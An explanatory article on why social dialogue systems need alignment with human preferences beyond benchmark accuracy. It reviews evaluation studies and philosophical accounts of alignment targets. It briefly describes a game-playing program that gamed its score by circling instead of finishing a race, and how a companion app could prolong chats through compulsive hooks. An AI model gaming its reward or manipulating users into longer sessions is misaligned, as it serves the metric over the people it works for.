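# Aligning conversational AI with human preferences as a goal distinct from accuracy

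## What a social dialogue system is and what accuracy scores leave out

A social dialogue system is a program that converses with people in settings where the conversation itself matters, not only the completion of a task. Examples include companion apps, and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude when someone uses them to talk over a quarrel or a worry. Developers often report the quality of the underlying models as accuracy on tests with known answers. Accuracy matters in conversation, since a kind reply that contains a false statement can do harm. But people also care how a reply addresses them, how long it is and whether it fits what they came for, and a factually correct reply can fail on all three.

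Aligning a social dialogue system means bringing what it says into line with the people who use it. There are several possible targets to choose from. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list, which includes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

### Booking a table and keeping company

Dialogue researchers have traditionally sorted their systems into two groups. A task-oriented system helps a user complete a specific task, such as booking a restaurant table. It has to find out the day, the time and the number of guests, and afterwards anyone can check whether the reservation is correct. An open-domain system keeps the user company by talking about whatever they bring up, and the conversation produces no comparable result to check.

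Some dialogue systems are both task-oriented and social. In *Social Influence Dialogue Systems*, Chawla, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe a program that tries to persuade a reluctant user to exercise. It uses small talk and empathy to pursue this goal, which the user may not share. They propose judging such systems on the quality of the language, the outcome, and how the other party feels about the exchange, all together. In their example, a price negotiation might still be called a failure if the buyer gets an excellent deal but the seller ends up hating the buyer. Completing the task is therefore not enough to show that the conversation went well.

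Today's general assistants do both jobs. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes ChatGPT as able to book a doctor's appointment, help a user prepare for a hard conversation with a boss, and act as a sounding board for someone who feels stuck.

How much conversational AI use is social depends on what counts as social. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* draws on 1.5 million conversations and classes 49% of messages as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" and 11% as "Expressing", which mostly covers personal reflection, exploration and play. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in roughly 6% of sampled conversations, and that 12% of these guidance conversations were about relationships.

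Surveys, which count people instead of messages, give a different picture. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support, and about four in ten reported using them to search for information. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adult internet users turn to AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes". That category is much wider than emotional support, and it includes the use of general-purpose chatbots, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot given as examples. The survey figures are consistent with message counts, because someone who asks a chatbot for comfort once a month counts fully in a survey but adds little to a tally of messages.

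### How developers make and test an assistant

An assistant starts out as a base model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The base model can reproduce many facts and styles, but developers have trained it only to continue text. Given a message from someone who wants advice, it may well continue the message itself, or add the sort of unkind comment that follows such messages on a forum.

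Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. In one form that Anthropic describes, Claude writes two replies to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well the replies follow a written description of the behaviour the company wants. In other forms, people do the grading.

A preference judgement is a person's statement that one reply or conversation is better than another, or a rating of a single one, such as a thumbs-up. Developers can use these judgements to train models or to compare finished systems. Preference-based training is any post-training that makes a model more likely to give the replies that judges prefer. It often uses a reward model, a second model that scores replies in the judges' place. When comparing systems, developers can calculate a win rate. If judges look at 100 pairs of replies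 and choose system A's reply in 70 of them, A has a win rate of 70%.

A benchmark is a fixed test on which developers compare models. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right, so the calculation is a simple one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of answers that match the key}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

Accuracy scores depend on having an answer key. A question about the boiling point of ethanol has a correct answer to check against, but much of what people say to an assistant in casual conversation doesn't.

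### Three correct replies to one message

Suppose a user writes that a close friend, Sam, stopped replying three weeks ago, and asks what to do. Here are three replies an assistant might give.

- A brisk reply: "Three weeks of silence can have many causes, and you can't tell which from the silence alone. Send Sam one short message, then leave the next move to Sam."
- A warm reply: "I'm sorry. Three weeks is a long time to wait to hear from someone you're close to. Silence like this can have many causes, such as work, illness, low spirits or something that happened between you, and you can't tell which from the silence alone. You could send Sam one short message that doesn't ask for anything back. After that, give it time, and try to spend some of that time with people whose company is easy."
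- A questioning reply: "Did anything happen between you and Sam before the messages stopped? I ask because silence can have many causes, and you can't tell which from the silence alone. If nothing comes to mind, one short message to Sam is a sensible start."

The obvious key for scoring the three replies on accuracy has two factual points: silence can have many causes, and silence alone does not reveal which. All three replies make both points and say nothing false, so each scores two out of two. Adding the practical advice to the key would keep the scores equal, because all three recommend one short message. Adding more factual points would not separate them either, because the replies contain the same facts and differ in tone, length and whether they ask something first.

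Users would still prefer some replies to others. Someone on a bus who only wants to know whether to text again would probably take the brisk reply, while someone who has been lying awake over it might find that reply cold. A user who had a row with Sam the day before the silence began would get the most from the question, because the row changes what the message to Sam should contain. Chen and colleagues give a similar invented case. A man tells a support program that he dislikes his exercise schedule. The program asks whether he has lost motivation and learns that he is still keen but wants more variety, with some swimming. If the program had guessed, it would quite likely have been wrong. But a question takes up one of the user's turns, and a user with nothing to add may find it tiresome.

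Appropriate manner also depends on who is talking to whom. *SocialDial* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of Chinese dialogues labelled for social norms. According to the paper, a blunt request with no politeness marker is rude between colleagues but perfectly proper within a family. A grader who checked only the content of the request would miss the offence, because the content is the same in both cases.

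A developer could write a key that favors replies to personal dilemmas that ask a question before they advise. Developers do something like this. OpenAI reports working with over 90 physicians on scoring guides for complex conversations, and its stated policy on a question such as whether to leave a boyfriend is that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh pros and cons. The questioning reply probably wins by that standard. But the standard comes from somebody's decision about what a good conversation is, not from the facts about Sam, and a different team could reasonably decide otherwise. Anthropic, which also trains its models towards a written standard, says that many questions remain open about what good guidance from AI means and how to measure it. Scoring guides are useful, but a high score shows agreement with the people who wrote the guide, and users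 may not agree with them.

### How dialogue research met the problem earlier

Researchers ran into this difficulty well before large assistants existed. In the mid-2010s they had begun to train neural networks on large collections of online conversation, and they needed a cheap way to tell whether one network talked better than another. Many borrowed a score from machine translation. BLEU compares a program's output with a reference text that a human wrote, and counts shared words and phrases. In the version that looks at single words and word pairs, with equal weights, the score is

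$$\text{BLEU-2} = b\,\sqrt{P_1 P_2}$$

where $P_1$ is the share of the program's words that also occur in the reference, $P_2$ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and $b$ lowers the score of outputs that are too short. BLEU-4 extends the count to runs of three and four words. Because the formula multiplies the shares together, a single share of zero brings the whole score to zero unless one adds a small correction.

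This is a reasonable way to judge a translation, because the source text limits what a good output can be, but a good chat reply can vary far more. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one person suggests seeing a film that evening. In the reference reply, the other person hates the idea and wants to do something active. A program that replies with enthusiasm and mentions a new film about Turing has given a good reply, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) attributes this problem to the "vast space of acceptable outputs in natural conversation". If the warm reply about Sam were the reference, the questioning reply would lose marks simply for being different.

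To find out how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate replies were to 20 contexts from Twitter chat and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each context had five replies: one written for it by a person, three chosen or generated by different programs, and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. On the Twitter replies, BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. On the Ubuntu replies, its correlation was 0.04, and none of the nine automatic scores they tested correlated significantly with the ratings.

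Some of the agreement on Twitter also depended on punctuation and very common words. After the team removed them, the correlation between BLEU-2 scores and the volunteers' ratings fell to 0.20. Replies whose length differed from the reference by six words or more also got clearly lower BLEU-2 scores, though the volunteers rated them about the same as the rest.

This was a small study. The volunteers all came from one university's computer science department, and each context had only one reference reply. Liu and colleagues allow that BLEU may do better on narrower tasks. Still, they included a check that disposes of the easiest excuse. When they split the volunteers at random into two halves, the ratings of one half correlated with those of the other at about 0.95. People largely agreed on which replies were appropriate, so noise in the ratings cannot explain the poor match. (The random replies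 in the mix must have made agreement easier, but they should have made the job easier for BLEU too.)

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google presented Meena, a chatbot that learned to predict the next piece of text from 40 billion words of public social media conversation. They asked crowd workers whether each of its replies made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is specific. The chatbot's score is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

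The second question, whether a reply is specific, was needed because vague replies can still be sensible. The team built a dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time. None of the dummy's replies were specific, so its average across the two measures was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT. In free conversation, people averaged 86%, the full version of Meena 79%, and the rival chatbots 56% or less.

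These ratings were a clear improvement on word overlap, and they addressed the nonsensical and bland replies common in chatbots at the time. But they would not distinguish between the three replies about Sam, because all three make sense and fit the message. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not cover empathy, which they suggest as a possible addition along with humour. They used only two simple questions partly because raters agree less on more subjective ones, and even on specificity agreement was only 66%.

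The measure of human-like talk left out some qualities people look for in a companion. One rival, the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, was designed for empathy and long-term engagement, and the volunteers who talked to it reported that it showed empathy and personality. Yet it came last, with a score of 31%. The test conditions may have lowered its score, since most volunteers shared one account and the public version was limited.

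The better a version of Meena predicted unseen conversation, the higher people scored it for sense and specificity, and the correlation was strong ($R^2 = 0.93$). This suggests that learning to predict text can substantially improve these two qualities without any training on what people like.

A developer of a social dialogue system therefore has to ask first whether a separate goal is needed, or whether more accurate models already give the replies people prefer. If it is needed, the developer has to decide what the system should be aligned with, whose judgements should count as evidence of it, and how the model should learn from those judgements, over single replies and over whole conversations. Before deciding whether to release the system, the developer then has to check whether people prefer the result, whether it has stayed accurate, and whether they could be approving of something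 that harms them.

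## Testing whether accuracy already predicts what people prefer

If people always preferred the more accurate model, a developer could work on accuracy alone and good conversation would come with it. To test this, researchers score several models on benchmarks, ask people to judge the same models' replies, and calculate how closely the two sets of scores move together. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

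$$r = \frac{\sum_m (B_m-\bar{B})(H_m-\bar{H})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (B_m-\bar{B})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (H_m-\bar{H})^2}}$$

where $B_m$ is the benchmark score of model $m$, $H_m$ is its average rating from people, and a bar marks the average over all the models. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and −1 that they lie on a falling one. Each model supplies one point, however many people rate it.

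### Evidence that benchmarks predict preference

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that accuracy predicts preference. The researchers tested four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a common measure of its size). They scored each version on 160 benchmarks, which included tests of common sense, reading, world knowledge and code. Paid annotators then compared each version's replies with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a scale from 1 to 7, with at least three people judging every pair. The 2,104 annotators judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, and the researchers sorted the results into 55 categories.

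Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most categories of human judgement, including general dialogue. The team also fitted a linear formula to three of the four models, used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. If this held generally, developers could replace much of their slow, expensive human evaluation with cheap benchmarks.

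There were exceptions. For safety prompts and prompts meant to draw out dishonest or harmful replies, ratings tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks are not very good. Ratings for open question answering and language assistance showed no correlation with most benchmarks. One example prompt for language assistance asks the model to make the sentence "I need you to stop parking in my space" friendlier, a task that depends on tone and has no facts to get right.

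### Four models that differ mainly in size

The large numbers of judges and conversations make each model's average rating more precise, but every correlation still has only four points, one per model. If ratings and benchmark scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every value of $r$ between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four points. About one benchmark in ten would then show a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 by chance. The study contains 8,800 correlations (160 times 55), but they all use the same four models, so they aren't independent evidence as results from separate experiments could be.

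Model size is a likelier explanation than luck for such a consistent pattern. Larger models of the same family tend to do better at almost everything, and any two scores that improve with size will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Size would also explain the successful predictions. If ratings rise smoothly with size, the ratings at three sizes are enough to estimate the fourth.

Statisticians call a single quantity that lies behind many different scores a general factor. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such factors by breaking their table of correlations down into independent patterns. They found three patterns, the most that four models allow, and describe the dominant one as "general ability". The limit is three because, when each model's score is written as its distance from the four-model average, the distances add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth. The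 number of patterns therefore doesn't show how many qualities people care about.

A general ability factor can also hide differences in manner. Suppose that a model's rating is the sum of its ability and its manner, that people care about both equally, and that the benchmark measures ability alone. If ability and manner vary independently across models, the correlation between benchmark and rating is

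$$r = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2}}$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the spread of ability among the models and $\sigma_s$ is the spread of manner. When ability varies three times as much as manner, $r$ is 0.95. When it varies half as much, $r$ is 0.45. People care about manner exactly as much in both cases. The four Llama models are closer to the first case, because they differ greatly in size and had the same kind of post-training. If all four gave the brisk reply to the message about Sam, their ratings could not reveal that people wanted the warm one.

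Schaeffer and colleagues chose one model family to keep other differences small, and they warn that the small sample may limit how far the results apply to other models. Their study supports only the conclusion that, within one family, people usually prefer the larger, more accurate version.

With enough models, a test can check whether accuracy predicts preference among large models alone. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) did this with over 4,000 models, using reward models in place of human judges. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the plain average of the benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking. Among those with at least 70 billion, the correlation was 0.15. With a second reward model, both figures were close to zero. Both correlations with the first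 reward model are weak, though the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between them may be partly due to chance.

The team then gave each benchmark question its own weight, learned from preference rankings of smaller models. For the largest models, this raised the correlation with the first reward model from 0.15 to 0.71, and with the second from 0.04 to 0.33. Some questions evidently carry information about preference that a plain average hides. But because the weights are learned from preference rankings, a developer using this method would still have to find out what people prefer.

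A more direct test is to change a model's manner without making it larger, as training on preference judgements does. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and people preferred a small version's replies to those of a base model over a hundred times its size.

### Accurate models and liked models

Several later studies question the value of benchmark scores, but they don't all measure preference. Some test whether people prefer more accurate models. Others test whether an accurate model helps people do a task better, or whether a model with a good average score does well every time. A model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another.

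*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 388 people about seven assistants in late 2025. Its comparisons between assistants use a second wave of 237 people. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, despite what the paper calls vast differences in benchmark performance. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. Both groups were rating the same product, so its accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference, and habit and expectations probably explain more.

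The survey is limited because Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through technology forums, and because only 59 people in the second wave used Claude and 58 used DeepSeek, too few to detect a modest difference. It also covered whole products, including their price, interface and content rules, whereas people on public leaderboards vote between two anonymous replies. False statements were among the most common frustrations on every platform, so these users did care about accuracy.

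Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built the *UXBench* test from logs of over 70,000 everyday interactions with a widely used Chinese assistant. For one part, they took 4,900 requests where the assistant's reply had drawn explicit negative feedback and had 26 models answer them again. A reward model that the team had trained on users' likes and dislikes then rated each new reply as good or bad. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 57.1% of its replies rated good. Claude Opus 4.7, which the paper describes as a state-of-the-art coding model, scored 44.5%, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro at 49.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 30.8%, below the older GPT-5 at 34.7%.

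Across 16 of the models, newer releases tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.52), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.85, so the true relation could be anything from negligible to strong. Release date is also only a rough stand-in for accuracy, and the scores come from a reward model, not users. As a check, the team asked five people to compare 30 pairs of replies, and on average they preferred the reply marked as good 83.3% of the time. That is encouraging, but 30 pairs is a small sample.

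The feedback helps explain why ability does not fully predict liking. Users most often praised the replies they liked for accuracy and faulted those they disliked for excessive length.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether models could tell how users had reacted. They showed each model 1,000 replies that users had liked and 1,000 that they had disliked. No general model recognised more than 65.1% of the disliked replies, and DeepSeek V3 recognised only 11.6% because it judged nearly every reply satisfactory. The team's own reward model, trained on about 17,000 examples of real feedback, recognised 72.4%. So general ability gives a model only some knowledge of what users dislike, and the model can learn more from their feedback.

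*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotional conversation, separates reading a person's feelings from picking the reply that person wants. Eleven US adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on assigned topics such as money and friends. They then went back over every turn, labelled their feelings, noted what the chatbot had done and what they would have wanted it to do, and wrote their own ideal reply. Finally, they compared the original reply, a second one that the chatbot wrote after seeing their wishes, and their own.

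Eleven models predicted these judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at picking which of two replies a participant preferred, with 64.6% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was worst at predicting participants' yes-or-no answers about how they wanted the chatbot to behave, with 76.7% correct, while Mistral Large was best with 82.7%. For five of the models, rankings of replies had, on average, a slight negative correlation with participants' rankings. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that models' rankings on emotion recognition, preference prediction and reply quality are largely independent of one another.

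The study had only eleven participants, and the task is hard for people too. When three annotators tried to predict the participants' choices in seven of the conversations, they were right between 50% and 72.2% of the time. The participants never rated the eleven models' own replies, so the study is better evidence that these skills are separate than that people like one model more than another.

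Part of the difficulty is that different people want different replies, as they would to the message about Sam. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a follow-up to the Chinese study, found that information about the user helped most when several replies were plausible and the dialogue alone did not show which one would suit that person. Stronger general models and longer deliberation did not reliably make up for missing information.

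On this evidence, accuracy predicts which model people prefer fairly well when one model is much more capable than the other, but only weakly when their abilities are similar. Two versions of the same assistant are usually similar in ability, so a developer choosing between them has to measure preference separately. The developer also needs to keep checking accuracy, because training a model to be warmer can make its answers less accurate.

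### What people get right with a model's help

An accurate model does not always make its user more accurate. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral scenarios from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, into conversations. In the main study, 650 paid participants answered some questions alone and others with the help of either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. When using a chatbot, they had to send it at least one message but could ask whatever they liked. The team also put the same questions directly to each model 50 times.

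When the models worked alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they had first tried the question themselves. Across questions, a model's accuracy on its own correlated with the joint accuracy of person and model at only about 0.45. The correlation would have been around 0.9 if talking to a person made no difference. GPT-4o was still the better model for users, but by much less than the benchmark suggested.

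Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user copies the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined conversations about questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. The user had often asked a related but different question, or left out a figure the problem needed. Even so, the chatbots helped more than they hurt. With a chatbot, people corrected 54% of the answers they had first got wrong on their own, and changed only 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

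The gap was wider in a trial of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they fall ill. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

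Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these people did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

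Information got lost in both directions between people and the model. The model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people described their symptoms incompletely. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important. When the model did mention the right condition, it often mentioned wrong ones too, and people were poor at telling which to trust. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions poorly predicted these problems. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

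Both experiments gave people assigned tasks and used models from 2024. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than a volunteer reading about it, and newer models may ask better questions. More recent evidence exists for trained staff but not for the public. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which some clinical officers had a language model's help and others did not. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, and the adjusted difference was not significant. A modest benefit remains possible, since failures were rare in both groups.

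None of these trials was designed to test which model people liked best, so their results are not evidence about that. They are still relevant to social conversation, where people also leave things out. Someone who asks about Sam's silence without mentioning the row gives the model an incomplete account, much like a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

Even a model that matches expert judgement may not help the people it is meant for. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts, who had watched the lessons on video, and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$, which takes every pair of lessons and asks whether two sources put them in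 the same order. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite orders.

The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match pupils' learning gains any better, and often matched them worse. Hardy and Kim also combined the models' ratings, and giving more weight to models that scored higher on benchmarks of teaching knowledge often made the combined ratings match learning gains less well. Estimates of learning gains are noisy, transcripts leave out much of what an observer sees, and rating lessons is a different task from conversation. But a developer who judges an assistant by how well its advice agrees with experts' could have the same problem, and would find out only by checking what happened to the people who took the advice.

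### Good averages and uneven replies

An accuracy score is an average, so models with the same score can behave very differently. For example, a single benchmark run would not distinguish between two models that each average 80% if one always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of being right each time someone asks it any question. If a user asks the same question five times, the first model is right all five times on 80% of questions, and the second on only about 33% ($0.8^5$).

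Repeating a question word for word, as Chang and colleagues did, reveals this kind of unevenness. People add another kind because they word the same request in different ways. In the medical trial, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example, so it does not show how often such reversals happen, but an average score would not reveal it.

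Simulated users can also hide the problem. When the same team replaced its participants with a language model playing the patient, all ten attempts were right about what to do, or all ten were wrong, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Real people's results varied much more. But Chang and colleagues improved a simulated user by training it on conversations from their own study. On new questions, the correlation between its results and those of real users rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

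In Hardy and Kim's study of lesson ratings, the choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation in the models' errors, and the choice of prompt for about 2%. Particular combinations accounted for larger shares, such as a certain model rating a certain aspect of a certain lesson (19%). Switching to a model with a better average would therefore be an unreliable fix, because the new model would probably make errors on different lessons.

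Accuracy can also fall within a single conversation. Lubrano and colleagues found that models described a chatbot's behaviour correctly 86.6% of the time in the first third of a conversation and 83.2% in the last third. The drop is small, but the conversations were short, and many people talk to companion apps for much longer.

The drop is larger when the user is already annoyed. In another part of their test, Hong and colleagues gave models 500 conversations in which the user had just complained. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 12.8% good replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had led on ordinary requests, managed 9.2%. About 46% of all replies were mainly apologies, while fewer than 4% simply fixed the mistake. DeepSeek V3, which had one of the lowest scores, relied most on asking the user what was wrong. A question may be the best first reply to someone worried about Sam, but a user who has just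 explained what went wrong is unlikely to want another one. In the assistant's logs, over 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to a complaint.

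## Choosing the target: human behaviour, goals, preferences or interests

A developer who wants to measure something besides accuracy has to specify what it is. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they lost their job and that their sister told their parents before they could. The user asks for help writing a message to her that shows how angry they are. The best reply depends on whether the developer has chosen human behaviour, goals, preferences or interests as the target.

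- Human behaviour: what a person would typically say in the assistant's place. A friend would probably write, "She did what? I'd be furious. How did your parents take it?" and might never get round to a draft.
- The user's goal: the outcome the user is trying to bring about. If the user wants the sister to stop passing on private news, a short, firm draft will probably work best: "You told Mum and Dad about my job before I could. That was my news to tell. Please don't do it again."
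- The user's preferences: the reply the user would rate highest. In the middle of a quarrel, this may be a scorching draft: "You couldn't keep your mouth shut for one day, could you? Don't bother calling."
- The user's interests: what is good for the user, whether or not they ask for it or approve of it at the time. Someone out of work may soon need a sister's help, so the assistant might offer a draft but suggest leaving it until morning.

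An accuracy test would not distinguish between these replies, or between the three about Sam. The targets don't always conflict. A calmer user might rate the firm draft highest, and that draft might also work and do them the most good. The choice of target matters when the user is angry, lonely or mistaken, and people are often in one of these states when they use a social dialogue system.

Researchers have measures for two of the targets, behaviour and preferences. Behavioural alignment is how closely a model predicts or reproduces what people do, and preference alignment is how closely its replies match what people say or show they want. Goals and interests are harder to measure because researchers have to find out what happened after the conversation ended.

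### What a developer could align an assistant with

Philosophers draw finer distinctions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers six possible targets, most of which address a problem with the previous one.

The simplest target is the person's instructions, but a system that takes them literally can go badly wrong, as when King Midas got his wish and everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel's modern example is a program that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles collecting points, and never finished the race. Following the person's intentions avoids this, though a system needs a good grasp of language and culture to work out what someone means. Intentions can also rest on a mistake. For example, the person may be wrong to think the sister told the parents, who may have heard from a neighbour.

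The next candidate is revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's behaviour. The same behaviour fits many explanations. A user who picks the harshest of three drafts may want to hurt the sister, may want her to take the complaint seriously, or may be venting with no intention of sending anything. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. Some want to control or hurt others. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, so a system that gives them only what they want could keep them in that position.

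Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Targeting them avoids many mistakes, but someone has to correct the preferences people actually show, and a well-informed person can still want something cruel or self-destructive.

Interests include health, security, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about which aims are rational, and a system that served them would not assist in self-harm. But one person's interests alone can't determine what the system should do, because stealing may be in that person's interest and other people have interests too.

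Gabriel's last candidate is values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. This approach can combine the others, for instance by letting users direct the assistant as they like unless that would harm someone else. Gabriel favours an approach of this kind but admits that it is hard to decide which principles to adopt and who may choose them. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, without first settling which moral theory is true.

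This list omits human behaviour as a target in its own right. Revealed preferences are what a person's behaviour suggests they want, whereas a system with high behavioural alignment reproduces the behaviour itself, including its unwanted parts.

### The case for preferences, and choices people regret

There are good reasons to target preferences. The user has known the sister for decades, while the assistant has read two sentences about her. A user who has put up with her indiscretions for twenty years may be right to send the scorching draft. An assistant that overrules users for their own good needs a theory of what is good for people, and in practice the company that built the assistant will supply that theory.

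Preferences are also much easier to observe. A user can choose between two drafts in seconds, whereas the effect on the family may take months to appear and happens out of the developer's sight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises preferences as a general target but accepts them for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they weigh price against quality.

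Behaviour is easy to observe, but it can mislead because people sometimes choose what they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

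Online platforms have the host's problem when they treat long sessions as a sign of happy users. To show how this goes wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one takes the next item (a post, say, or a video) whenever the current one appeals to it. The forward-looking one decides whether to visit the platform at all, and can end the session only when the impulsive one loses interest. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ to the forward-looking self are

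$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average value of an item while the forward-looking self is still interested, and $W$ is the value of doing something else with the time. After each item, $q$ is the chance that the forward-looking self still wants more, and $p$ is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the time when the user has had enough but keeps going. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

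With $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$, $q = 0.9$ and no impulsive use ($p = 0$), the average session lasts 10 items and brings a benefit of 5. If the platform makes its content harder to put down and $p$ rises to 0.8, sessions grow to 14 items, but the benefit falls to 1. If the platform instead makes the content interesting for longer, raising $q$ to about 0.93, sessions also grow to 14 items, but the benefit rises to 7. A developer who looks only at session length can't tell these cases apart. With $q$ still at 0.9, pushing $p$ above about 0.83 makes the expected benefit negative, and the user quits altogether.

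The model describes feeds in which each item is independent of the last, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what came before. But a companion app that ended every message with a teasing question could raise $p$ in much the same way. Longer chats are an implicit signal, meaning evidence of liking that comes from behaviour rather than a rating, and the model shows that such evidence can mislead. It doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

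Kleinberg and colleagues treat the wishes of a person's forward-looking self as that person's real preferences. Their argument is therefore against inferring preferences from behaviour, and it leaves open whether satisfying people's considered preferences is the right aim.

### Objections to preferences as the aim

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it often isn't. Part of their case concerns how researchers infer preferences. A common method assumes that people choose well on the whole but make random errors, so that the probability of choosing an option $c$ is

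$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, E[U(c)])$$

where $E[U(c)]$ is the value the person expects from the option and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose what they value. Suppose the user values the firm draft one unit more than the scorching one, and $\beta = 1$. The formula then predicts that they will choose the firm draft about 73% of the time. With enough choices, a researcher could recover the underlying preference in spite of the lapses.

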